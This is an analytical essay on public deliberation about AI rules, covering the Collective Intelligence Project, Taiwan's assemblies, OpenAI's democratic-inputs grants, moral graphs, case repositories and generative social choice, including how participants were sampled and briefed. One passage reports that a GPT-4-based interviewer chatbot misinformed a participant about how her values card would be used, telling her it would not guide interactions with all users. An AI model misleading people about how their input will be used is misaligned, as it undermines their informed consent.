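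Voters in 2023 ranked attachment to chatbots low, so a company that had chosen its tests from their ranking would have left the emotional effects of chatbots until late. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project worked with mental-health professionals on tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal users and psychotic symptoms, because it saw such crises increasing by the month. *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, reports that 13.7 per cent of participants in its surveys that year said someone they knew had had a deeply concerning or reality-distorting experience with AI. These findings don't prove the voters wrong, since they could have cared about attachment while ranking it below other concerns, and attachment is a different problem from psychosis.

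Siddarth and Huang's answer was to divide the work between the public and experts. Siddarth told an OpenAI event that one can't ask people which evaluations, or tests of a model's abilities and behavior, they would design. Andresen reports that Huang said the public's worries should count, but that experts know what can plausibly be tested. This division addresses laypeople's inability to design tests, but it doesn't correct their guesses about likelihood, because experts who start from the public's ranking adopt those guesses too.

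The discussion with OpenAI did more to correct mistakes, though only for six people, whom the organisers chose from the first few volunteers. One of them learned that chatbots do not generally learn directly from conversations with users, so he could not teach his chatbot new traits. He wished somebody had made this public. People in the exercise with Anthropic who voted for a chatbot that learns from its mistakes may have had the same misconception. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended that companies explain such basics inside their products.

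OpenAI joined this discussion and considered and responded to the report, as it had agreed to do. It also sent the poll to a subset of ChatGPT users, but the report does not include their answers. In its response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needs more thorough evaluation and pointed to work already under way, including its grants for democratic input. The Collective Intelligence Project had announced that the results would inform model evaluations and release criteria, but OpenAI did not commit to a particular test or date.

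### Experts at the table in Taiwan

The Taiwanese assemblies gave participants much more help. The first, in 2023, adapted vTaiwan, an earlier Taiwanese method of public consultation, and its conclusions were intended for use in the Ideathon, a public competition for ideas. By 1 August, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on Polis. One of the most popular statements, with 95 per cent agreement among 145 voters, was that AI-generated content should be labelled with the sources it refers to.

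Workshops in Taipei and Tainan followed, with a total of 95 people. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs describes the method in *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*. Each workshop opened with a short play in which an office worker enters an AI-assisted picture in a photo competition and schoolchildren mock a boy using the face-swapping program he wrote. The plan then called for tables of ten, with six people from relevant communities, two experts and two facilitators. Each table had one topic, such as intellectual property, and a sheet of scenarios and risks to work through.

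More than 60 per cent of participants worked in digital technology or design, and most had volunteered through the Ideathon. The National Chengchi University team that ran the workshops still warned that participants might not fully understand their assigned topics. Many lacked experience of the practical limits of AI, and the team doubted that citizen consensus could make up for this. It recommended narrower topics and people with hands-on experience.

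The ministry's second assembly, on 23 March 2024, was a deliberative poll about how large online platforms should use AI against false information. The ministry ran it with National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. It sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, received 1,760 valid responses, and brought 447 people together online in groups of about ten. Participants received a booklet, prepared with advice from seven experts, that gave arguments for and against each proposal. They also watched two videos of four and a half minutes each. Each group then chose two questions for a panel of eight specialists in fields such as computer science and AI law.

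Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, later said that the 447 participants mirrored the population in gender, education, residence and occupation. The figures in *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, do not support this for education or occupation. The organisers selected people by gender, age and residence. They also wanted 53.6 per cent to need a computer or the internet at work, as in the Taiwanese workforce, but the share in the group they analysed was 92.7 per cent. Only 11.7 per cent of the group had no education beyond secondary or vocational school. The organisers had not screened out uninformed people, but people at ease with technology were probably more likely to answer a text message about AI and give up an afternoon for it.

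The average score on a knowledge quiz rose from 3.48 correct answers to 3.97. The ministry does not give the number of questions, but about half an answer is a small gain for this much preparation. Participants also became more aware of both the benefits and harms of AI. The share who saw a positive effect on their personal lives rose by 14.6 percentage points, and the share who saw a negative effect on daily life rose by 18.8 points.

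Most policy opinions moved only a few points. The large exception was support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content, which fell by 27.5 points to 55.6 per cent. The ministry does not explain the fall. Participants may have learned that people who spread fakes can evade a detection system more easily once they know how it works. If so, the briefing did what it should, by informing participants of a drawback they might not have considered.

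*Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that the assembly's first question was whether stronger self-regulation by platforms or stronger government supervision is preferable. The briefing did not settle it. Afterwards, 85.3 per cent agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for the integrity of information and 86.2 per cent agreed that the government should, so at least seven in ten must have agreed with both. Agreement on platform responsibility was 3.2 points lower than before the discussion, according to a Japanese wiki note, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*.

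In April 2024 the ministry discussed the results with international technology companies, which were open to submitting their language models to its new evaluation centre. The ministry also connects the assembly with a draft anti-fraud law that bans fraudulent content in online advertisements and requires notices on advertisements that contain deepfakes of people. Tang has since presented the assembly as a response to fraudulent advertisements made with deepfakes, but none of the policy proposals in the ministry's published results mentions fraud or advertising, and the ministry says only that the results correspond to the draft. The results gave the government public support for more labelling and supervision, but there is no clear evidence that they changed the law.

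### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project's main public exercise is now Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys it launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The project recruits participants through Prolific, a company that supplies people for online studies, and questions them on Remesh's platform in sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. The format is a collective dialogue, in which many people answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. According to the project's *Global Dialogues*, each round combines recurring questions, scenarios about how a model should respond, and questions from companies, governments and researchers.

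The Collective Intelligence Project says it ran six rounds in 2025 with over 10,000 participants. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) counts about 7,500 people in seven rounds, the latest with 1,022 people from 65 countries. The higher figure may include people the researchers later removed, but neither source explains the difference.

The two sources also describe the sample differently. The review of 2025 calls Global Dialogues "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI, and in a blog comment the Collective Intelligence Project described one round as a stratified representative sample. Hadfield, who works there, and Konya call the sampling purposive, which means that the researchers choose whom to recruit instead of drawing people at random. Their index measures how well the result matches the world's population:

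GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the sample in group *i* and *qᵢ* is that group's share of the population. If half of a population lived in cities but 70 per cent of a sample did, the score would be 1 − ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8, and matching the population would mean replacing a fifth of the sample.

Global Dialogues scores 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continents, but only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age, so about two-thirds of the sample would have to be in different combinations to match the world population. Because there are 2,699 such combinations, a sample of 1,000 can score at most about 0.79, and Global Dialogues reaches 43 per cent of that. Large probability surveys that cover fewer countries score even lower against the world population. The index also doesn't measure knowledge. A sample with a perfect score could still consist of people who have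 signed up for online studies, who probably use digital technology more than their neighbours do.

Participants' lack of technical knowledge matters more for some questions than for others. Some questions are about their own experience, which they know better than any expert. For example, 47 per cent said that talking to chatbots makes them more certain of their beliefs. Other questions require a forecast. The 58 per cent who agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives were partly judging what AI can do, and perhaps mostly judging their representatives. The organisation describes the answers as considered judgements that people reach after seeing trade-offs and disagreement, but sessions last an hour at most, which leaves little time to learn facts.

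### What the organisers learned

In its review of the first nine months, the Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people can have nuanced conversations about AI and agree far more than policymakers do. For every few hundred statements that found consensus, only a few were divisive. The review also reported problems with participants' understanding, which it treated largely as something to fix with better tools, clearer interfaces and rewording of what people submit. It added that online methods exclude people with little digital experience. The university team in Taiwan saw the lack of knowledge as a limit on what a public consensus can decide, however good the tools. The team's evidence is an impression from two workshops, but these had experts at the tables and an unusually technical group of participants.

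*Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) makes the more general objection that polls give only broad indications of how the public may judge different proposals for regulating AI. This objection applies more to Global Dialogues than to the Taiwanese assemblies.

The Collective Intelligence Project and the Taiwanese university team largely agree that public input does not guarantee influence. The Project described most participatory processes, including its own, as advisory and dependent on voluntary commitments that create little accountability. The university team wrote that no deliberation can guarantee what officials will do with its conclusions. More recently, the Project has tried to give public input more influence through Weval, a platform that turns people's priorities into tests of AI models. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped to produce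 one set of tests, which has 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging political bias. The Project says that such tests influenced how companies tuned and released models in 2025, but its review does not name a model that changed as a result.

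## OpenAI's democratic-inputs grants: briefings, discussion and expert help

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways of deciding which rules AI systems should follow. Its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), listed "insufficiently informed participants" among what can undermine a democratic process. It asked for deliberation in which people argue from their values rather than from "superficial misunderstandings".

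Applicants could choose from eight questions about model behaviour, such as when an AI assistant may give medical advice, or write their own. Each team had to build a prototype, involve at least 500 people, release its code and publish a report by 20 October 2023. OpenAI did not intend the results to bind its decisions, "at least for now", and said the specific answers mattered less than progress in the methods. A team could therefore succeed on OpenAI's terms even if its participants gave poorly informed answers.

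Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries responded, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten winners. The teams showed their prototypes in September at an event recorded in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), where an OpenAI speaker asked how to write information packets for a public that is "highly uncertain about AI". The teams' answers differed widely. The table draws partly on the project list that OpenAI (2023) keeps with the teams' code. A dash means that the list mentions no background material for that project.

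| Team | Question or task for participants | Background or help |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Dialogues | How should AI assistants handle medical advice, wars and vaccines? | A lesson on AI assistants and the subject |
| Deliberation at Scale | Discuss AI policy in small video groups | An AI facilitator |
| Rappler | How should AI systems behave? | A chatbot moderator |
| Inclusive.AI | Whom should an image generator show for "CEO" or "nurse"? | Individual and group deliberation before a vote |
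| vTaiwan and Chatham House | What should come first in governing AI? Should its answers on human rights vary by place? | Seed statements and a learning resource |
| Case Law for AI Policy | How should an assistant respond in this case? | Dimensions of the case, set out by experts |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Which values matter in this scenario? | A chatbot that presents the scenario |
| Generative Social Choice | Give opinions in free text, for condensing into a few statements | – |
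| Aligned | Which guidelines should AI models follow? | – |
| Ubuntu-AI | Contribute African designs for machine learning, for payment | – |

### From public opinion to a draft policy

The Collective Dialogues team combined teaching, public votes and expert advice. It was led by Andrew Konya of Remesh, the dialogue company, and included researchers who had worked on peace negotiations. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, describe three trials with the American public, on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. They chose vaccines to see whether the process could cope with a politically divisive subject. Each trial took about two weeks, cost roughly $10,000 and went through five steps:

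1. Between 250 and 300 people received a lesson on AI assistants and the subject of the trial. They then answered open questions and voted on one another's answers.
2. Software ranked the answers by their support across demographic groups. The language model GPT-4 turned the best-supported ones into 30 to 40 policy clauses, of which the organisers usually kept 7 to 15.
3. Experts commented on the draft, and the organisers revised it.
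4. Another 250 to 300 people received a lesson, read the draft, raised concerns and gave reasons for and against it. The organisers revised it again.
5. About 1,000 people received a lesson, the final text and a selection of those reasons. They voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

Nobody could vote on hundreds of answers in the opening session, so a statistical model predicted the missing votes. The score for answer *i* was its agreement in the least favourable group:

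*bᵢ* = min(*aᵢ₁*, *aᵢ₂*, …, *aᵢN*)

Here *aᵢⱼ* is the share of group *j* that agrees. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another agree, the score is 0.80, whereas the Polis product would be 0.72. The groups also came from categories such as age, religion and political party rather than from voting patterns.

GPT-4 then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the most relevant answer justified each clause. The organisers multiplied this estimate by the answer's score. For example, a clause about linking to reputable medical sources received 0.8 for justification and the answer scored 0.6, giving 0.48. This ranking lets the organisers trace a clause back to a participant's answer, though it depends on GPT-4 interpreting the clause and the answer correctly.

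The organisers found the experts through their personal networks. They included doctors, medical researchers, UN personnel and AI policy specialists, who advised on the text and did not take questions from the participants. In the medical trial, the draft referred to "trusted sources" without defining them. A doctor suggested a ranking, and the organisers added a clause that put medical societies' guidelines first, followed by meta-analyses (which pool the results of earlier studies), single randomised trials, observational studies and, last, doctors' opinions.

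In the final vote, 64 per cent supported that clause, the second-lowest figure in the medical policy. Some voters may not have known what a meta-analysis was, while others may have understood the ranking and objected to putting doctors last. The vote does not distinguish between these reasons for withholding support, which is a general difficulty with asking laypeople to approve an expert's wording.

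### What the support figures mean

Support for the finished policies was high:

| Policy | Overall support, % | Lowest support in any demographic group, % | Support for individual clauses, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75 | 70 | 63–81 |
| Wars and conflicts | 81 | 75 | 76–94 |
| Vaccine information | 78 | 72 | 64–95 |

Support for the vaccine policy was lowest among Republicans, at 72 per cent, which is still high for the subject. Among Democrats it was 87 per cent. Attitudes to AI divided people more than demographics did. In the medical trial, 87 per cent of people who were more excited than concerned about AI supported the policy, compared with 54 per cent of those who were more concerned than excited. If the organisers had counted attitudes to AI among their groups, the lowest support in any group would have been 54 per cent instead of 70.

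The sample also overrepresented people excited about AI, who made up 31 per cent of it but only 10 per cent of Americans in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey. People concerned about AI made up 26 per cent of the sample, compared with 52 per cent in Pew's survey. Weighting the three attitude groups to Pew's figures lowers support for the medical policy from 75 to about 66 per cent, which is a majority but not a consensus. Konya and colleagues acknowledge the problem and estimate that true support could be as much as ten points lower.

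It is harder to tell what people had learned. The organisers wrote the lessons and gave everyone the same one, whatever they already knew. Konya and colleagues describe no quiz or other check of understanding, but they did ask some questions twice. More participants said the public has useful insights for guiding AI after the opening and review sessions than before them, and support for a policy rose each time after people had voted on its individual clauses. They treat these increases as basic evidence of deliberation. Reading the clauses closely may well have helped people understand the policy, but an increase in support, or in confidence in the public, isn't evidence that it did. Support could also have risen simply because people had agreed with the text clause by clause.

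Some answers in the trial about vaccines suggest that the lesson left gaps in participants' knowledge. The organisers asked what an AI should do when medical experts disagree or the public debate is heated. An estimated 55 per cent agreed that it should rely heavily on sources such as the American and international health authorities. The same share agreed with an answer that "the vaccine" should not be taken until there had been proper human studies, because animals respond differently. Whoever wrote that answer seems to have believed that vaccines reach the public without human trials. The final policy included a clause, supported by 83 per cent, telling the AI to explain clinical trials and regulatory approval. The clause is a sensible response to the misconception, whether or not the organisers had that answer in mind.

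Another clause required the AI always to state that it is not a qualified medical professional and can make mistakes. It got 81 per cent support, the highest of any clause in the medical policy. In the earlier exercise with Anthropic, a seed statement against giving an impression of medical authority did not make the final list. The later participants had received a lesson and were considering medical advice specifically, and either could explain the difference.

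Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the process works only for subjects the public can learn about quickly. They suggest letting participants question experts, or adding chatbots that adapt the lesson to each person. They also had no objective measure of a policy's quality. A comparison using GPT-4 found no conflict between the policies and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but it classified most pairs of clauses as unrelated. Every session also included a few people who felt strongly that stopping an AI assistant from answering certain questions was wrong under any circumstances, a disagreement that more teaching probably would not have resolved.

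### Discussion and voting in the other projects

Deliberation at Scale, a mostly Dutch consortium, used a website to match people for small video calls facilitated by AI. According to Innovation Origins' *What did OpenAI think of it?*, the team concluded that talking on the platform helped people form opinions. Participants also became more likely to think the public capable of helping to guide AI. These effects concern opinions and confidence, not factual knowledge, and participants can correct one another's mistakes about AI only if one of them knows better.

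Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, built a chat room where ChatGPT played "Rai", the moderator of an online focus group on how AI systems should behave. A chatbot can run many groups at once and may be able to answer basic questions, but here OpenAI's own product was leading a discussion about rules for products like it. The team, which held focus groups both online and in person, also had trouble with automatic transcription of Tagalog and other Philippine languages. When the software mishears participants, their views are recorded inaccurately, however much they know.

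In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues worked with people with disabilities and people from the Global South, groups that developers seldom consult. They asked participants how an image generator should respond to a prompt such as "CEO" or "nurse" that doesn't specify the person's appearance. Participants deliberated alone and in groups, then voted on proposals. The question needs less technical knowledge than most, since anyone can look at a row of pictures and see whether the people are all alike.

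The researchers randomly varied the voting method and the distribution of tokens. Some participants ranked the options, and others used quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes for an option requires *n*² tokens. With 100 tokens, a person can cast ten votes for one option or five for each of four. Some groups received equal numbers of tokens and others a 20/80 split. Different combinations produced different winners, so the result depended on the voting rules as well as on what people thought. Participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens as the most democratic combination, but this judgement about fairness doesn't show that they understood image generators.

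A later study came closer to comparing participants' views with informed opinion. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten journalists to learn how experts interpret politically sensitive videos, then had 114 people deliberate about such videos on the same platform.

### Broad agreement and a harder question

The remaining project that tried to inform people was Recursive Public, run by vTaiwan, the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) report in *Recursive Public* that 528 people took part in an international group, 327 in an international youth group and 212 in Taiwan. They also give a total of just over 700 for the online consultations, without explaining the difference. The team recruited through newsletters, social media and its own contacts, and did not aim for a representative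 sample. Half of the international group worked in or around AI. The team did not test this group's knowledge of AI but asked members how experienced they felt with it, and most placed themselves about halfway between beginner and expert.

Participants voted on Polis. The team intended its seed statements partly to educate participants by showing them a range of views before they wrote their own statements. For a discussion of human rights and local culture, the team also worked with experts from several fields to prepare a learning resource. Devine and colleagues don't report how many people read it or what they learned.

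The international group proposed priorities for governing AI, and 307 of its 389 statements reached at least 70 per cent agreement. The youth group then considered whether AI should adapt its answers to local laws and culture on subjects such as women's rights, and only 2 of its 51 statements reached that level. Devine and colleagues conclude that consensus on broad questions may break down when people face narrower decisions. The two groups had different members, so this comparison is suggestive at best, but the votes within the youth group fit the same conclusion. Of those who took a side, 58 per cent agreed that ChatGPT's answers should reflect religious traditions in very religious countries, but only 21 per cent agreed that its answers on women's rights should differ by country. In some countries the first policy would almost certainly lead to the second, and a participant who hadn't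 thought of such a case could support one and reject the other without noticing a conflict.

Another statement, that AI should not make decisions where there is an ethical dilemma, won 102 votes to 36. This rule is hard for a chatbot to follow, because it has to respond in some way when someone asks about a dilemma, and declining to help is also a decision.

In Taiwan, about 40 people later met in person, including indigenous people, recent immigrants and officials from AI-related agencies. Most agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an answer is biased, but disagreed about who should. They also favoured letting users switch between versions of an answer. The meeting seems to have encouraged participation, since another 36 people added their opinions online afterwards.

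### OpenAI's lessons and what followed

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) reports that many teams found public views changed often, "even day-to-day". OpenAI concluded that a process should be thorough enough to capture deeper values that change less, and also sensitive or frequent enough to detect real changes of view. However, it published no rate of change, and the changes could have had several causes. People may have learned something, the teams may have reached different people on different days, or participants may have had no settled view and answered more or less at random. Consulting more often would help if people were learning, but would only collect more noise if they had no settled view.

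Participants seemed to expect that the policies would need to change. All three Collective Dialogues policies included a clause saying that the policy should be updated as understanding and AI's capabilities develop, and the clause had average support of 85 per cent. This is a reasonable request from people who know they are judging an unfamiliar technology.

OpenAI also reported that most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide, and that some online samples leaned towards optimism about AI. Both problems limit what a briefing can achieve. The people with the least experience of AI were the hardest to recruit, so few of them were briefed, and the teams learned little about how well their methods would have worked for this group.

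OpenAI responded by forming a Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models. The company planned further pilots with the grant teams' prototypes, but its plan did not include adopting any policy the participants had drafted. VentureBeat's reporter admitted to giggling at the announcement, given the company's commercial focus. When OpenAI surveyed the public about its Model Spec in 2025, it asked people to rank answers to prompts rather than draft rules.

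Some of the prototypes were also used for other purposes. In DW Akademie's *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI*, Rappler said that local governments had drawn up policies after using its tool to consult residents, and that it had made money from AI-powered market research.

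## Asking for values and judgements on cases instead of rules

Three of the teams OpenAI funded asked participants for values, judgements or opinions instead of asking them to write or approve rules. Democratic Fine-Tuning asked what people pay attention to when they face a hard choice. Case Law for AI Policy asked whether a particular answer to a particular question was appropriate, and Generative Social Choice let people give opinions in their own words. The Democratic Fine-Tuning and Case Law teams objected mainly that general principles are vague, but their questions also seem easier to answer for someone who doesn't know how a model is trained.

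### From a hard question to a moral graph

The Meaning Alignment Institute first described its trial in October 2023, in *OpenAI x DFT*. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) give the fullest account in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They list some of the statements that participants in the exercise with Anthropic had supported, such as "The AI should be fun", and doubt that two people who vote for such a statement share a value. In a talk with the same title, Klingefjord (2024) makes the same complaint about the word "freedom" in Anthropic's constitution, since people may understand the word in entirely different ways.

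Their own definition comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A value is a criterion that people use in making choices and that is more than a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the wish for intimacy is a value in this sense. The team writes each value down as a list of things to pay attention to, which it gets from participants in five steps:

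1. The participant picks one of three requests to ChatGPT. A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks for a personal story, or for someone the participant admires, and what that person would pay attention to.
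3. The chatbot turns the replies into a "values card", which has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list. The participant can ask for changes. Software merges cards that express the same value.
4. GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. The participant reads three of them and says whether the person became wiser.
5. If a majority says yes, the team draws a link from the old value to the new one, for a context such as advising someone in distress. The values and links together make up the moral graph.

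Here, a new value is "wiser" than an old one if someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns.

The trial involved 500 Americans, recruited through Prolific to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97 per cent arrived at a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links.

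The method can drop a participant's factual claims without anyone checking them, as happened in one published interview. The participant began by writing that abortion is murder and that the baby feels pain and has a soul. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. The final card, "Religious Adherence", was about helping users follow their religious beliefs. It left out her claim about pain, which is at least partly factual. Klingefjord and colleagues regard the loss of slogans as an advantage, because the values behind opposed slogans may not conflict.

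The participant then objected that the card should apply only to Christians, because encouraging people to follow another faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users" and asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT. She accepted the card on that basis, but repeated that it should apply only to fellow Christians. The team was in fact building one shared graph to train a model on, so the chatbot had misinformed her about the purpose of her contribution. She could describe what mattered to her without knowing how training works, but she needed to know who would be affected before she could agree to the card.

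### How votes select a winner

Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values in each context with PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if links lead to it from other values, especially from values that themselves score highly:

PR(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*u*)/*L*(*u*)

Here *N* is the number of values, the sum is over every value *u* that links to *v*, and *L*(*u*) is the number of outgoing links from *u*. The constant *d* is usually 0.85. If a value has no outgoing links, its score is divided equally among all the values.

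For example, three values could guide the answer to the parent: instilling discipline (A), sparking the child's curiosity (B), and finding out why he avoids his homework (C). A and B come from the trial, but C and the votes are invented. Of 50 people who read a story about someone moving from A to B, 40 say the person became wiser. Of 30 who read about someone moving from B to C, 16 say so. Nobody compares A with C. The graph is then A → B → C, and the scores are about 0.18 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.47 for C.

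B would win a vote count by 40 to 16, but C wins under PageRank because B's support passes along the link to C. A value that few people have thought of can therefore win. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job. An employer could ask everyone for the best person they know, then ask those people the same question, instead of having everyone vote for a candidate.

The result can also depend on very few people. If one of the 16 voters changed their mind, the move from B to C would lose its majority, the link would disappear, and B would win. The method also assumes that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues think their data support this for one step, but call for more research. If voters also judged that moving from C to A made a person wiser, all three values would score one third and none would win. The real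 graph contained one small cycle like this, and the team ignored its links.

### Did people with relevant experience have more influence?

Klingefjord and colleagues chose not to brief participants because, they argue, previously unrecognised expertise cannot emerge if organisers select the experts in advance or give everyone those experts' materials. They hoped participants would instead recognise such expertise in one another's values.

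They tested this on the abortion question, treating women who had had or considered an abortion as the experts. They used GPT-4 to find 60 conversations in which participants mentioned such an experience. These conversations produced 20 different values, and the most common was "Informed Autonomy", at 22 per cent. As they added more participants' votes, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

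This is encouraging, but it is one value in one scenario. Most of the 60 conversations led to other values, and the woman who arrived at "Religious Adherence" may well have been among them, so people with the relevant experience disagreed. Having faced the decision also gives them no special knowledge of what a chatbot can do or how its answer would affect thousands of different users.

After the process, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 70.3 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values. The paper also reports that 89 per cent thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. Elsewhere it describes the same figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, which is a much stronger claim.

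The team also ran two Polis votes with 300 Americans each, one modelled on Anthropic's exercise and one about the abortion request. The moral graph process got higher ratings on every question about legitimacy. But its participants had spent several minutes answering a chatbot's questions about their lives, which may make people feel represented regardless of how their answers are later used.

Participants also saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and chose the ones they thought wise to apply. They chose 38.2 per cent of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3 per cent of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations. The cards may instead be so general that they suit almost any situation, which is close to the fault the team found in written principles. The software had picked cards similar to each participant's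 own value, which makes either explanation harder to establish.

To train a model on the graph, a developer would identify the context of a conversation, look up the highest-ranked value for that context, and have people or another model grade possible answers against the list on that value's card. The researchers had not tested this in the 2024 paper and did not know whether users would prefer the resulting model. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a further project to train an open-source model. The project raised $5,550, and he lists it as complete.

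### Case Law for AI Policy

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), by a team based at the University of Washington, takes its method from courts, which decide new cases partly by comparing them with old ones. In the paper, a case is a question that someone might ask an AI system, and a case repository is a collection of these questions with judgements about which kinds of answer are appropriate.

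The team started with 33 legal questions, many from a legal-advice forum on Reddit. In one, somebody has let a man stay in their apartment as a favour. He won't leave, and he hit his host when the host asked him for money he owed.

Twenty legal experts discussed the questions in August 2023, in groups of three or four. They considered five types of answer: a warning that the question may violate the content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, a specific answer with legal facts, and a follow-up question. They then explained which features of a case would change their minds about the right type. A University of Washington poster reports 28 such features across the workshops. For a mobile-game company that asked about its legal strategy, the features included where the company operates, whether children play its games and what data it collects.

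GPT-4 then rewrote the cases by changing one feature at a time. In one version the game company's advertisers collect no data, in another they collect data separately, and in a third they share it with the company. Members of the public see a case with five answers, one of each type. They rate each answer from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also edit cases that make no sense.

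This way, the experts identify the facts that matter and the public reacts to the result, but it creates a lot of work. If each of the 33 cases had five features with three variations each, changing one feature at a time would produce 495 new cases. Covering every combination would take 33 × 3⁵, or 8,019, and each case has five answers to rate. Changing one feature at a time keeps the number manageable but misses the effects of features in combination. For example, a game company's collection of location data might be acceptable unless its players are children.

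*Case Law Grounding (2023)* explains how a repository of past cases could guide later decisions. A person or a language model finds cases similar to the new one, selects those that should count as precedents, and decides the new case in line with them. The model can do this when it answers, so the repository doesn't have to be part of its training.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) notes that nobody had yet used the repository to train a model. He wrote most of the essay in 2024 and has since begun working with the team. His main criticism draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that any two cases are alike and unlike in infinitely many ways. Someone therefore has to decide which similarities count. Here the experts decide, which Caputo thinks undermines the variety of perspectives the method is supposed to allow. It also remains hard to predict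 which similarities a model will rely on in a new case.

The public's part was also less developed than the experts'. According to the University of Washington project page, the collection of public ratings was a pilot with results still to come. The workshops therefore show that lawyers can name the features that matter to them, but not that laypeople can judge the resulting cases well.

### A few statements for many opinions

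*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and Parkes, 2023) also starts from what people can say without preparation, but its method is designed to represent their disagreements instead of finding a winner. Participants write freely about a subject, and the method condenses their responses into a short list of statements. It uses a language model to write a statement that a given group would support and to predict how much each participant would agree with a new statement.

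The list should be proportional, so with 100 participants and five statements, each statement should represent about 20 people. If 60 people held one view and 40 another, five separate majority votes could produce five statements that all express the view of the 60, whereas a proportional list would have three statements for the 60 and two for the 40. Fish and colleagues prove that their procedure represents people in this sense if the model performs both tasks perfectly, then test how close a real model comes to this. In a trial on abortion policy with 100 US residents, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the five statements.

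A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice (2025)*, applied the approach to proposals for improving cities and to reviews of drugs. The method is good for finding out what people think, including what they are wrong about. If 20 of 100 participants believed that a chatbot remembers everything users tell it and passes it on to the police, a proportional list should include a statement representing them. A developer would then know about the belief but would still have to decide what to do about it, and the list would not settle how an AI should behave when statements on it conflict.

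### Fewer facts, or hidden ones?

People who judge finished answers don't have to predict how a rule will affect training, but they often need to know whether an answer is correct, and laypeople are not good at telling. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Cecchi and Maes, 2024) found that non-experts considered even low-accuracy AI answers valid and trustworthy, and were inclined to follow harmful advice in them. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), UK participants were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice about traffic, planning and property law than on lawyers' advice. ChatGPT's advice may sometimes have been better, but the result suggests that lay ratings measure how convincing an answer is as well as how good it is.

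A rater judging the case of the unwanted guest might approve of an answer that tells the host to change the locks. In many American states, a guest who has stayed long enough gains some of a tenant's rights, so locking him out can be illegal. A description written with the experts' help could mention how long the man has stayed and in which state, but the rater would still have to know why those details matter.

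A good case description can also make the task unrealistically easy. The variations in the repository include facts that lawyers had identified as important, but a person who asks a chatbot for help often doesn't know which facts to mention. Feng and colleagues say that cases without key details may make weak precedents, so a repository could end up with too few of the incomplete questions that people actually ask. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice (2026)*, which put legal questions to 23 chatbots released since 2023, suggests that this gap is serious. Lawyers who reviewed a sample of the conversations found that the chatbots failed to ask for relevant facts and that some of their advice was dangerous and could have consequences as severe as deportation or the loss of a home. A layperson may think an answer is complete even when the chatbot should have asked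 for more facts first.

The audit also found that newer chatbots refuse legal questions less often than early ones did, and it attributes the change to internal decisions at AI companies. Whether a chatbot should give legal advice at all was still an open question for the 2023 workshops. Companies have since largely settled it in practice, without waiting for the public's judgements.

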